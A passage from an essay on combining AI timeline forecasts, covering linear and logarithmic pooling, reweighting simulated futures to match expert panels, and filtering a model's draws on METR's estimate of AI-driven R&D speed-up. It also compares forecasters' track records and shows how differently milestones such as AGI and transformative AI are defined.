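| Semi-informative priors | 11% | 20% | after 2100 | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | 8% | 21% | after 2100 | 0.16 |
| Insights | 8% | 15% | after 3000 | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 0.03 |
| *Linear pool* | 27% | 54% | 2089 | |
| **Judgements** | | | | |
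| Samotsvety | 60% | 89% | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | 63% | 83% | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 60% | 97% | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 44% | 67% | 2060 | 0.12 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2022 | 40% | 74% | 2059 | 0.08 |
| *Logarithmic pool* | 57% | 88% | 2045 | |

Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors model treats AI research so far as a series of failed attempts and calculates the chance that the next one succeeds. The phase transitions model uses the intervals between past transformations of the economy, and the insights model counts how many of the necessary discoveries researchers have already made. Samotsvety is a team of forecasters with strong track records, and Karnofsky is a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell.

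Epoch AI chose the linear pool for the models because each starts from different assumptions. The probability of advanced AI by a given year is then the sum, over the models, of

P(the model's assumptions are right) × P(AI by that year, if they are right),

and the staff's weights stand in for the first factor. This treats the models as mutually exclusive and assumes that one of them is right. For the judgements, Epoch AI took the geometric mean of the odds, because these were people's final views, with everything they knew already included.

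The judgement-based forecasts mostly gave earlier dates than the models did. Epoch AI inferred that people's final views drew on a lot of information that none of the five models contained. It could not tell whether the forecasters had rejected the models or accepted their reasoning with different inputs. Epoch AI did not average the two aggregates, and averaging them would have counted some opinions twice. For instance, Cotra's personal forecast came from the biological anchors model with revised inputs.

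The staff disagreed so much about the weights that the model aggregate has little authority of its own. One person gave biological anchors 0.83 and another gave it 0.14. With the first person's weights, the published probabilities average about 41% by 2050, and with the second person's only 16%. Epoch AI warns that the choice of pooling rule matters even more than the weights, but for 2050 it matters less. With the average weights, the linear pool of the published probabilities is 29% and the logarithmic pool 24%. (The table's 27% comes from curves that Epoch AI fitted to the probabilities before averaging them.)

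Many forecasts have since moved much earlier. Metaculus's median for AGI was 2039 in October 2022. By 4 September 2026 it was February 2033, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues all thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The judgement aggregate had given transformative or general AI only a 25% chance by 2030. But in spring 2026 the LEAP experts' median for a demanding definition of AGI was still 2050. Anyone who reuses the 2089 or 2045 figure today is averaging opinions that several of the figure's sources have probably abandoned.

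### When a fixed weight makes no sense

A fixed weight implies that a source is equally reliable for every year and every route to advanced AI. A model that extrapolates spending on computing power might forecast the next five years well but the 2050s poorly. Whole brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a human brain, is only one possible route.

Letting the weights change with the date can produce impossible forecasts. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance of advanced AI by 2030 and 80% by 2035, while experts give 20% and 30%. A forecaster who gives the model 80% of the weight for 2030 and 30% for 2035 gets 60% by 2030 and 45% by 2035, but the probability of arrival can't be lower by a later date. Rennert and colleagues avoided this problem when they moved weight from their growth model to the economists, because income in 2100 and income in 2200 are separate quantities.

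For arrival dates, the forecaster can apply the changing weights to the chance that AI arrives in each period, given that it has not arrived earlier. In this example, the model's chance for 2031–2035 is 10/30, or 33%, and the experts' is 10/80, or 12.5%. The weighted average is about 19%. Adding that share of the remaining 40% to the 60% chance of arrival by 2030 gives a 67.5% chance by 2035.

Different routes to AI call for a different calculation altogether. Biological anchors gives 47% by 2050, mainly through machine learning, and the brain emulation model gives 25%. Their equal average is 36%. But if both estimates are right about their own routes, having a second route cannot make AI less likely than the first one does, so the answer must be at least 47%. If the routes were independent, it would be

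1 − 0.53 × 0.75 = 60%.

The routes to AI probably aren't independent. Epoch AI points out, for example, that people would have less reason to develop brain emulation if another kind of AI had already succeeded. Epoch AI gave the emulation model so little weight that assuming independence hardly affects its aggregate, but the error would matter more if the routes were weighted more evenly.

### Three methods that agreed

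The AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecast averages results from a single model. The project ran the model separately with each of its three methods for estimating when an automated coder will arrive (coding uplift, revenue and time horizons), then combined the results in a weighted mixture, or linear pool.

Lifland and colleagues gave uplift the most weight. They thought the uplift an automated coder would provide was clearer than the revenue or time horizon it would correspond to, and they expected the trend in uplift to stay closer to a simple exponential than the trend in time horizons. METR had argued similarly in February that rough estimates of uplift could narrow the range of dates for the milestone more than time horizons can. Time horizons are easier to measure than uplift. Revenue is easy to measure too, but it reflects coding ability less directly and can rise for other reasons,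 such as a company using more of its computing power to serve customers. According to a reader who quoted Kokotajlo's forecast page, uplift received 49.9% of the weight. On its own, the uplift method gave a median date of October 2027 for the automated coder, with a 10% chance by November 2026 and a 90% chance by May 2031.

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods had independently arrived at basically the same answer, and became slightly more confident in the forecast. That added confidence had to come from Kokotajlo's own judgement, because a linear pool's variance can't fall below the average variance of its components. The pool's variance is that average plus the variance of the components' means, which falls to zero when the means are the same.

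Agreement between methods should raise confidence in a forecast only if the methods could easily have disagreed. These methods relied on one person's inputs, and they also used the same forecasts of computing power and the same account of how automation speeds up research. They differed mainly in how they set the effective compute that an automated coder requires.

Methods with positively correlated errors agree more closely than independent ones, but their average is less accurate. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that three methods each give a date with a typical error of 24 months. If the errors are independent, two of the dates will typically differ by 34 months, and the average of all three will be wrong by about 14. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, two dates will typically differ by only 15 months, but the average of all three will be wrong by about 22, making it about as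 accurate as an average of 1.15 independent methods.

Within three months, the model turned out to have greatly underestimated how much AI would speed up AI progress. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated from a METR report on Anthropic that the speed-up was already a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's model-based forecast from August, the most aggressive of the three authors' forecasts, had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by then. Lifland and colleagues could not reach strong conclusions about the cause, but a mistake in the parts that all three methods shared would explain why the methods agreed despite the error.

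### Weighting scenarios by their fit to a forecast

Bayesian predictive synthesis gives averaging a more formal basis. It is a method for working out what a decision-maker should forecast after receiving other forecasts as information. In the version that Adrian and colleagues use, the resulting forecast is a linear pool that includes one extra distribution to cover the possibility that all the received forecasts are wrong.

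Adrian and colleagues apply it to scenarios that central-bank staff write by judgement, choosing the weights that bring the mixture of scenarios as close as possible to a statistical model's forecast, called the reference. To measure closeness, imagine that a coin toss decides whether an outcome comes from the mixture or from the reference. An observer who knows both distributions sees the outcome and works out how likely each source is. The expected misclassification rate is the average probability that the observer gives to the wrong source,

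Σ *f*(*x*)*p*(*x*) / [*f*(*x*) + *p*(*x*)],

where *f* is the mixture and *p* the reference. It is 50% when the two are identical and falls as they become easier to tell apart. For the model's 50/30/20 and the experts' 20/30/50, it is 44%.

Suppose experts describe two scenarios for AI. If current methods are enough, their probabilities for three successive date ranges are 80%, 15% and 5%. If AI needs a breakthrough, they are 10%, 50% and 40%. The reference is a model that gives 50%, 30% and 20%. Weighting the two scenarios at about 57% and 43% reproduces the model's forecast, which therefore implies a 57% probability that current methods are enough. That probability might be more informative than the model's median date, because an expert can judge whether it seems too high.

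Often no mixture fits so well. The extra distribution, or backstop, is centred on the scenarios but more spread out, so it can take some of the weight. Adrian and colleagues tested the method on scenarios that Federal Reserve staff wrote in December 2007 for economic growth in 2008. The staff's main forecast, a scenario with strong exports and the backstop each received 27% of the weight, and five other scenarios shared the rest. The backstop's large weight suggested that the staff's scenarios lacked a severe downturn, to which the reference gave a meaningful probability. After reweighting, the effective sample size was about 71% of the reference draws, so Adrian and colleagues call the scenario set about 29% incomplete. For the December 2018 scenarios, the backstop received only 8% of the weight, and the set was about 9% incomplete.

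These weights measure how much each scenario helps to match the reference, not how likely it is to come true. In 2007 a "credit crunch" scenario, with growth of −0.4%, received a weight of 8%, although it came closest to the recession that followed. The weights also depend heavily on the choice of reference. Replacing the New York Fed's forecast for 2019 with one from the Federal Reserve Board's staff raised the weight on the main forecast from 64% to 89%. In economics, the reference at least comes from a model based on decades of data. If a timeline model were used in the same way, the weights would measure how far the experts' scenarios agree with the modelers' assumptions.

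### Averaging compared with reweighting

Unlike reweighting, averaging can give probability to outcomes that the model never simulates. In the earlier example, where the model never simulates arrival after 2060 and experts give it 10%, an equal linear pool gives it 5%. But the pool produces a curve only for the milestone that both sources forecast, while reweighted draws also show how long superintelligence takes to follow. Rennert and colleagues' growth projections used both methods.

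With several experts, a forecaster who combines the methods can average first or tilt first. The order makes no difference, as noted earlier, when the targets are probabilities of the same date ranges, and a little algebra shows why. If the model gives a range probability *M* and an expert gives it *E*, tilting multiplies the weight of every draw in the range by *E*/*M*. For two experts, the average of the multipliers is

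½(*E*₁/*M* + *E*₂/*M*) = ½(*E*₁ + *E*₂)/*M*,

which is the multiplier for their average probability.

For average waiting times, a draw with a wait of *x* years gets a weight proportional to exp(λ*x*), and averaging two such curves with different values of λ doesn't produce another curve of the same form. In the earlier example, AI arrives after 2, 8 or 20 years with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. One expert expects an average wait of 4 years and another expects 16.

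| | 2 years | 8 years | 20 years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 7.4 years |
| Tilted to the first expert | 74.1% | 22.2% | 3.7% | 4 years |
| Tilted to the second expert | 11.0% | 16.8% | 72.2% | 16 years |
| Linear pool of the two tilted forecasts | 42.5% | 19.5% | 37.9% | 10 years |
| Model tilted to the experts' average | 36.2% | 29.1% | 34.8% | 10 years |
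| Logarithmic pool of the two tilted forecasts | 44.5% | 30.1% | 25.4% | 8.4 years |

Tilting once to the average of 10 years gives the distribution closest to the model's, with a relative entropy of 0.066. The linear pool of the separately tilted forecasts has the same average wait but a relative entropy of 0.090. It moves probability away from the middle because each expert's tilt shifts probability toward one end. The logarithmic pool averages the two values of λ instead of the two waiting times, so its average wait is not 10 years.

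Averaging the targets first makes sense if the experts are making noisy estimates of the same quantity. If one expert expects AI to come soon through current methods and the other thinks it needs a distant breakthrough, tilting to each target separately and using the linear pool is better, because it keeps the eight-year future as unlikely as both experts think it is.

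## Weighting forecasts by what has since happened

Epoch AI's staff could not agree on how far to trust the biological anchors model. Events can settle some such disputes. Suppose two forecasts start with equal weights. One gave a 60% chance that an AI system would pass a certain test by the end of the year, and the other gave 20%. If a system passes, the forecaster multiplies each weight by the probability that forecast gave to this result, then rescales the weights to total 100%, which makes them 75% and 25%. If none passes, the forecaster uses the probabilities of that result, 40% and 80%, and the weights become 33% and 67%.

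Reweighting a model to fit an expert panel, taking inputs from the panel and averaging with it all require someone to decide how much weight the panel deserves, and that person may judge no better than the panel does. Testing forecasts against what has since happened does not depend on anyone's reputation. The test applies equally to a simulation, a survey and a guess, and forecasters cannot change a probability they have already published. Outcomes also add information that none of the forecasts contained, while another expert may add only another reading of the same benchmark charts.

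### Filtering as Bayesian conditioning

The same rule applies inside a model, because every draw is a forecast in its own right. If draw *i* has weight *w*ᵢ and the forecaster then observes *y*, Bayes' theorem gives the new weight as

*w*ᵢ × P(*y* | draw *i*) / Σⱼ *w*ⱼ P(*y* | draw *j*).

Filtering is the special case in which P(*y* | draw *i*) is 1 for draws that agree with the observation and 0 for the rest.

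Both versions can be applied to the five-draw model from the beginning. Each draw implies a coding uplift for August 2027. Suppose researchers measure the uplift in that month and get 3.5. A strict filter might keep only the draws with uplifts between 2.5 and 4.5. A softer filter allows for measurement error. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, it multiplies the weight of a draw with uplift *u* by exp(−(*u* − 3.5)²/2).

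| Doubling time | Uplift in August 2027 | Automated coder arrives | Original weight | Strict filter | Soft filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 9.0 | January 2028 | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 5 months | 6.3 | May 2028 | 20% | 0 | 1% |
| 8 months | 3.8 | June 2029 | 20% | 50% | 41% |
| 12 months | 3.0 | November 2030 | 20% | 50% | 38% |
| 36 months | 2.3 | May 2039 | 20% | 0 | 20% |

The probability of an automated coder by the end of 2029 falls from 60% to 50% with the strict filter and to 42% with the soft one. The strict filter also discards the slowest draw, even though the measurement error is too large to rule it out.

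The 42% follows from the draws, the measurement and the size of the error. In entropic tilting, by contrast, the forecaster chooses the final probability and the computer finds weights to match it.

A strict Bayesian would treat an expert's opinion as an observation too, and ask how much more likely experts are to hold it in some futures than in others. Suppose a model gives advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and the experts give it 20%. If experts are three times as likely to give that forecast when AI will arrive after 2030 as when it will arrive by then, the odds of arrival by 2030 fall from 1:1 to 1:3, and the probability falls to 25%. If they are equally likely to give it in both cases, because they have only read the same benchmark results as the modeller, the probability should stay at 50%. Tilting moves it to the experts' 20% either way.

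### METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic

The best-documented use of filtering on AI timelines began with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 people there. Most of the METR staff came to believe that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

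Their main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), puts the yearly rise at about 15 points before that month and 29 points after it. It also reports that METR got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the test questions were.

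METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

Lifland and colleagues derived from this a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. The figure refers to the overall pace of AI progress, which is much harder to raise than the pace of programming. *My picture of the present in AI* had estimated that AI was making engineers 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the labour that goes into better algorithms, which also require computing power for experiments. Better algorithms are in turn only part of AI progress.

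Lifland and colleagues also used their model to reproduce the rough course of *AI 2027*, in which the speed-up reaches 1.7 in about April 2027. If the estimate for early November is right, the real world was five months ahead of that scenario.

### What the filter did to the forecast

Lifland and colleagues left the AI Futures Model and its input distributions unchanged and kept only the draws that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. In those draws, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the author who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

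They then added an estimate that the speed-up had been 1.2 in May 2026. This moved the date later because it removed the steepest curves, which had the earliest dates. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is fast, but many of the draws that matched November alone had risen even faster. In an invented draw that goes from 1.05 in May to 1.7 in November, the excess over 1 grows fourteenfold, which takes almost four doublings, while going from 1.2 to 1.7 takes fewer than two.

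Two points give little information about the path between them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for acceleration. If much of the rise came before July, growth since then has been slower than it would be on a smooth curve through the two points.

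Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler methods, most of which extend a recent trend without modelling how automation might steepen it.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered on November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
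| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| A small model by Tom Davidson, assuming software progress alone can feed on itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The July date for research taste leaves out uncertainty about the inputs, which the September date includes. For the speed-up per index point, the earlier date is based on the assumption that AI gave no meaningful help a year before, while the later date is based on staff's reports of that help, taken at face value.

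These six methods agree closely, but they are not independent. Several use data from one company, and the filtered model was used to decide which settings were plausible in the research-taste calculation. The latest date comes from the staff's reports, even though these seem to be the most enthusiastic evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff estimated in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

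The authors made all-things-considered forecasts rather than simply adopting the filtered result. They thought arrival was likely at some point in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that dates should move earlier, but he put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting.

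### Survivors from the tail

The August model had given a speed-up this large less than a 4% chance even with Kokotajlo's inputs, so fewer than 40 of every 1,000 draws reached it. Running more draws would reduce the sampling noise, but the few that reached 1.7 may still have done so for the wrong reason.

A draw can land in the tail only if some of its inputs are extreme. In most of the draws that pass the filter, AI already had unusually good research taste in September 2026, typically about that of a median human researcher. That leaves it only a short way to go, which is one reason the filtered model gives an earlier date than the straight-line method. But if progress sped up because of something the model represents poorly, AI's research taste may be no better than the authors thought in August, and the filtered draws would be wrong about 2027 even though they match November.

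METR's interviewees said that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people rather than by working alone, although some signs pointed to more autonomous work soon. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports that humans are still central to its research. Neither finding measures research taste directly, and a model with a median researcher's judgement might still need a lot of supervision. But the findings give some reason to doubt that the surviving forecasts describe the present correctly.

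When an event happens that a model gave only a 4% chance, that is also evidence against the model. Suppose that in August a forecaster was 90% confident in the model's equations and inputs, and thought a speed-up of 1.7 had a 30% chance if something important was wrong with them. Weighting each probability by the forecaster's confidence gives 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 and 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.030, so confidence in the model drops to about 55%. Filtering the draws without also lowering confidence in the model treats it as certainly right just after it has predicted badly. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model and did not find a clear one, so it was sensible to use a wider set of methods and give a less exact final forecast.

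### An observation that is partly an opinion

There is less reason to trust an event when it is itself an estimate. METR's staff estimated the 1.7-fold speed-up by calculating that one index had risen 1.9 times as fast, then guessing that 80% of the change was due to AI. Their range for overall progress was 1.3 to 3, which would give speed-ups due to AI of 1.24 to 2.6 with the same 80% share. If the share were 50%, the 1.9 figure would give a speed-up of 1.45.

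Outsiders can do little to narrow this down. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers go faster. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. The 1.9 is based on a published curve. According to 凤凰网, Lifland and colleagues say that there is much less public evidence for the 1.7.

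The people who saw the evidence were unsure too. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team, and quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who agreed that AI was speeding up research but found it "hard to say exactly how much". METR says the true acceleration could be smaller than its estimate, because the index covers tasks with checkable answers and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could also be larger, because some growth rates had recently risen again.

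How closely a draw has to match such an estimate can matter more than the estimate itself. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance to a speed-up of 1.2, 36% to 1.4 and 4% to 1.7, and a new estimate puts the speed-up at 1.7, with a typical error of 0.3. A filter that keeps only exact matches raises the probability of 1.7 from 4% to 100%. Bayes' theorem raises it to about 10% and makes 1.4 the most likely value, because the estimate is more likely to be too high than the model's 4% outcome is to be true. This calculation relies on the same model whose reliability is now in question. A forecaster with little faith in the August distribution should give the estimate more weight, but the result would then depend mostly on METR's judgement and very little on the simulated futures.

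In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks before November's report, in a document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5, and argues that many people who changed their forecasts in November should have done so sooner. A forecaster who applied Bayes' theorem to each report as it came out would have changed their forecast in steps. But it would be a mistake to treat the reports as separate observations. Infobae explains that an earlier Anthropic figure of 1.7 for the index became METR's 1.9 when METR added data from unreleased models, so the two estimates share most of their data.

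### How forecasters have scored

An average can also weight forecasters by their past accuracy. Resources for the Future did this for economists by asking them questions with known answers. There is now a short record of real forecasts about AI. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares about 18 months of progress with earlier predictions, including Todd's own answers as a member of the LEAP panel.

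| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 (most panelists were lower) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 (well above the panel's average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
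| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most panelists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

In Todd's assessment, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though Todd notes that formal validation of the result could take several years. Forecasters correctly expected that AI would have had no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

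Correct forecasts are weaker evidence of a group's accuracy when the developments they predicted share a cause. Suppose one group gave a 40% chance to each of ten developments, another group gave 20%, and all ten happened. If the developments were independent, the first group's forecasts would gain a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, in weight relative to the second's. But Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and that many of Todd's own forecasts fell halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. If all ten developments resulted from the faster trend, they are closer to a single test, and the factor is nearer to 2.

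How accurate a forecast looks can also depend on when it is checked and by which measure. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 for about two years, then moved to the end of 2030 by January 2026 as events seemed to run slower than the scenario. Lifland's moved from 2031 to 2035 during 2025. Reweighting forecasts by their results in late 2025 would therefore have reduced the weight on early dates. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues were still considering what would follow if events continued at roughly 65% of the scenario's speed. By September, Anthropic's annualized revenue was around $65 billion, compared with $38 billion for the scenario's leading company, and by November the estimated speed-up was also five months ahead of the scenario.

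### Comparing like with like on task length

LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizon are among the few that can be checked directly against a later measurement. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panelists forecast the longest coding tasks that any AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the expected increase had occurred before the survey closed.

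Panelists had in effect forecast a slowdown. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months. Earlier in April, Kokotajlo and Lifland had put the current doubling time at 4 and 4.5 months. Those rates would have given 5.5 to 6.4 hours by the end of the year. Todd, who had predicted 6 hours, considered that forecast on track in October.

Such a comparison is fair only if the success rate and the set of tasks are the same. Models can complete much longer tasks at a 50% success rate than at 80%. The choice of tasks may matter even more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check as on METR's set. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it is two or three times shorter than on METR's. Comparing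 LEAP's 3.4-hour forecast with a figure for easily checked tasks would therefore make the panel look far too cautious, while comparing it with a figure for everyday company work could make the forecast look too bold.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasters should watch the figures on everyday work. The length of real research tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's chart implied. OpenAI's report shows rapid improvement from a low base. Between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A modeller who filtered simulated futures on these figures might well keep slower ones than a modeller who filtered on Anthropic's benchmark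 scores, and events do not determine which of the two measures a forecaster should use.

### From next year's scores to the date of advanced AI

A good short-range record is evidence that a forecaster understands current trends and responds to news. Company leaders, for instance, can see models their companies have not yet released. That helps them forecast the next six or twelve months, but not the 2030s.

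Failed short-range predictions can discredit a long-range forecast when both rest on the same reasoning. Someone who expected AGI in 2050 because benchmark progress was about to stall should now move that date earlier. There is much less reason to revise a 2050 forecast based on the view that companies will take decades to make AI reliable at whole jobs, since a person with that view could have predicted every benchmark score correctly. Lifland made a moderate revision in July 2022, moving the median date for AGI from about 2060 to about 2050 after badly underestimating progress on two benchmarks.

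LEAP's panelists changed their long-range views only slightly between summer 2025 and spring 2026. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters also no longer expected slower progress than experts did on task length. They expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030. A weighting that penalises superforecasters for their forecasts of 2025 might therefore be out of date.

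Events are most useful for choosing between long-range forecasts when the forecasts differ about the near term. Suppose that under one theory current methods are enough for advanced AI, and under another it needs a distant breakthrough. If a higher mathematics score next year has a 90% chance under the first theory and an 80% chance under the second, seeing it happen multiplies the odds in favor of the first by only 1.125. If AI completing most week-long research projects unaided by the end of 2027 has a 70% chance under the first and a 10% chance under the second, seeing that happen multiplies the odds by seven.

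A simulation produces intermediate forecasts automatically, because each draw has a value for every month. Experts who give only a date have to supply them separately. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits Anthropic with making a prediction, but says it would have been better if the company had defined it more precisely and said what should happen before then. The post sets out what progress up to 2027 would have to look like for the prediction to be likely, so readers can begin to judge the prediction before the date arrives.

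## Whether models and experts are forecasting the same event

Every method of combining a model with a panel assumes that both forecast the date of the same event under the same conditions. Reweighting simulated futures to match a panel's probability of "AGI by 2035" makes no sense if the simulation tracks a different milestone. This mistake is easy to make because forecasters use similar names for different milestones and sometimes don't define them. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the latest *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without stating what would count as AGI.

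Even a written definition of AGI leaves room for disagreement. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% of the researchers thought such a system already existed, while 52% thought reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

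### Milestones and conditions

The table sets out the main milestones in use.

| Milestone | What has to happen | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI coding | Development goes as fast as is technically feasible |
| Superhuman AI researcher (AI Futures Project) | AI makes human AI researchers obsolete | Same |
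| Top-expert-dominating AI (AI Futures Project) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Same |
| AGI (LEAP) | AI on sale at a limited price outperforms strong professionals in non-physical occupations | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists |
| High-level machine intelligence (ESPAI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Feasible, even if nobody adopts it; no major disruption to science |
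| Full automation of labour (ESPAI) | For every occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply | Feasible, even if nobody adopts it |
| Transformative AI (Epoch AI) | AI could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did | AI would have this effect if widely deployed |
| Transformative AI (survey of tournament participants) | World output grows more than 15% above its previous peak in a year | Deployment has to have happened |

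*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by the research organisation RAND, separates three stages that forecasters often confuse: a capability exists somewhere, companies build it into widely used products, and it measurably changes the economy or society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Electrification took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months), so the delay for AI might be much shorter.

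Most of the milestones in the table belong to the first stage. The two versions of transformative AI belong to different stages because one requires only a capability and the other requires an economic boom. Averaging forecasts of the two would mix views about the technology with views about how quickly businesses adopt it.

Forecasts of the same milestone can assume different conditions. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they had not made clear whether their forecasts allowed for government intervention. Their supplementary materials implied that the forecasts did, but some of the authors had assumed the opposite. Their forecasts now exclude such intervention.

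Suppose a model gives advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 at full speed. A panelist accepts that figure but sees a 30% chance of a deliberate slowdown, which would cut the probability to 10%. The panelist's overall forecast is

0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%.

Reweighting the model to 38% would treat an opinion about politics as doubt about the technology, and would give more weight to draws in which research is difficult or computing power is scarce. The forecaster should ask the panelist separately for the full-speed probability and the chance of a slowdown.

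### All tasks or all occupations

The best-known effect of wording on AI timelines comes from the 2023 ESPAI survey, where the 50% date was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a consistent person would not expect all occupations to be automated later than all tasks.

Grace explains in *FAQ*, a guide to the survey's methods, that the organisers ask almost identical questions in each round and have kept the alternative wordings because the wording affected people's answers. The gap has therefore been visible in every round. The 2024 dates below come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), and the earlier ones from Grace and colleagues.

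| Survey | 50% chance: all tasks | 50% chance: all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2024 round collected answers from 1,580 researchers in December of that year. The organisers published the results only in September 2026, so the answers predate almost two years of progress.

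Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they mention two other differences between the questions. Only people who forecast tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who forecast occupations first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then thought of an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about an occupation that is hard to automate could easily lead them to forecast a later date.

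RAND's review mistakenly attributes the later date to a requirement for economic deployment as well as capability. Both questions told respondents to think about "feasibility, not adoption".

The choice between the survey's answers for tasks and for occupations would dominate any combined forecast. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of full automation by 2047 and 95% by 2116. Reweighting 1,000 draws from the model so that their median matches the survey's date for tasks, 2047, leaves the weights unchanged. Matching its date for occupations, 2116, multiplies the weight of the latest 5% of draws by ten and reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to 190.

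### How the analysis changes the date

Adamczewski tested how much the 2023 dates depend on the curve fitted to each person's answers and on the way analysts combine the curves.

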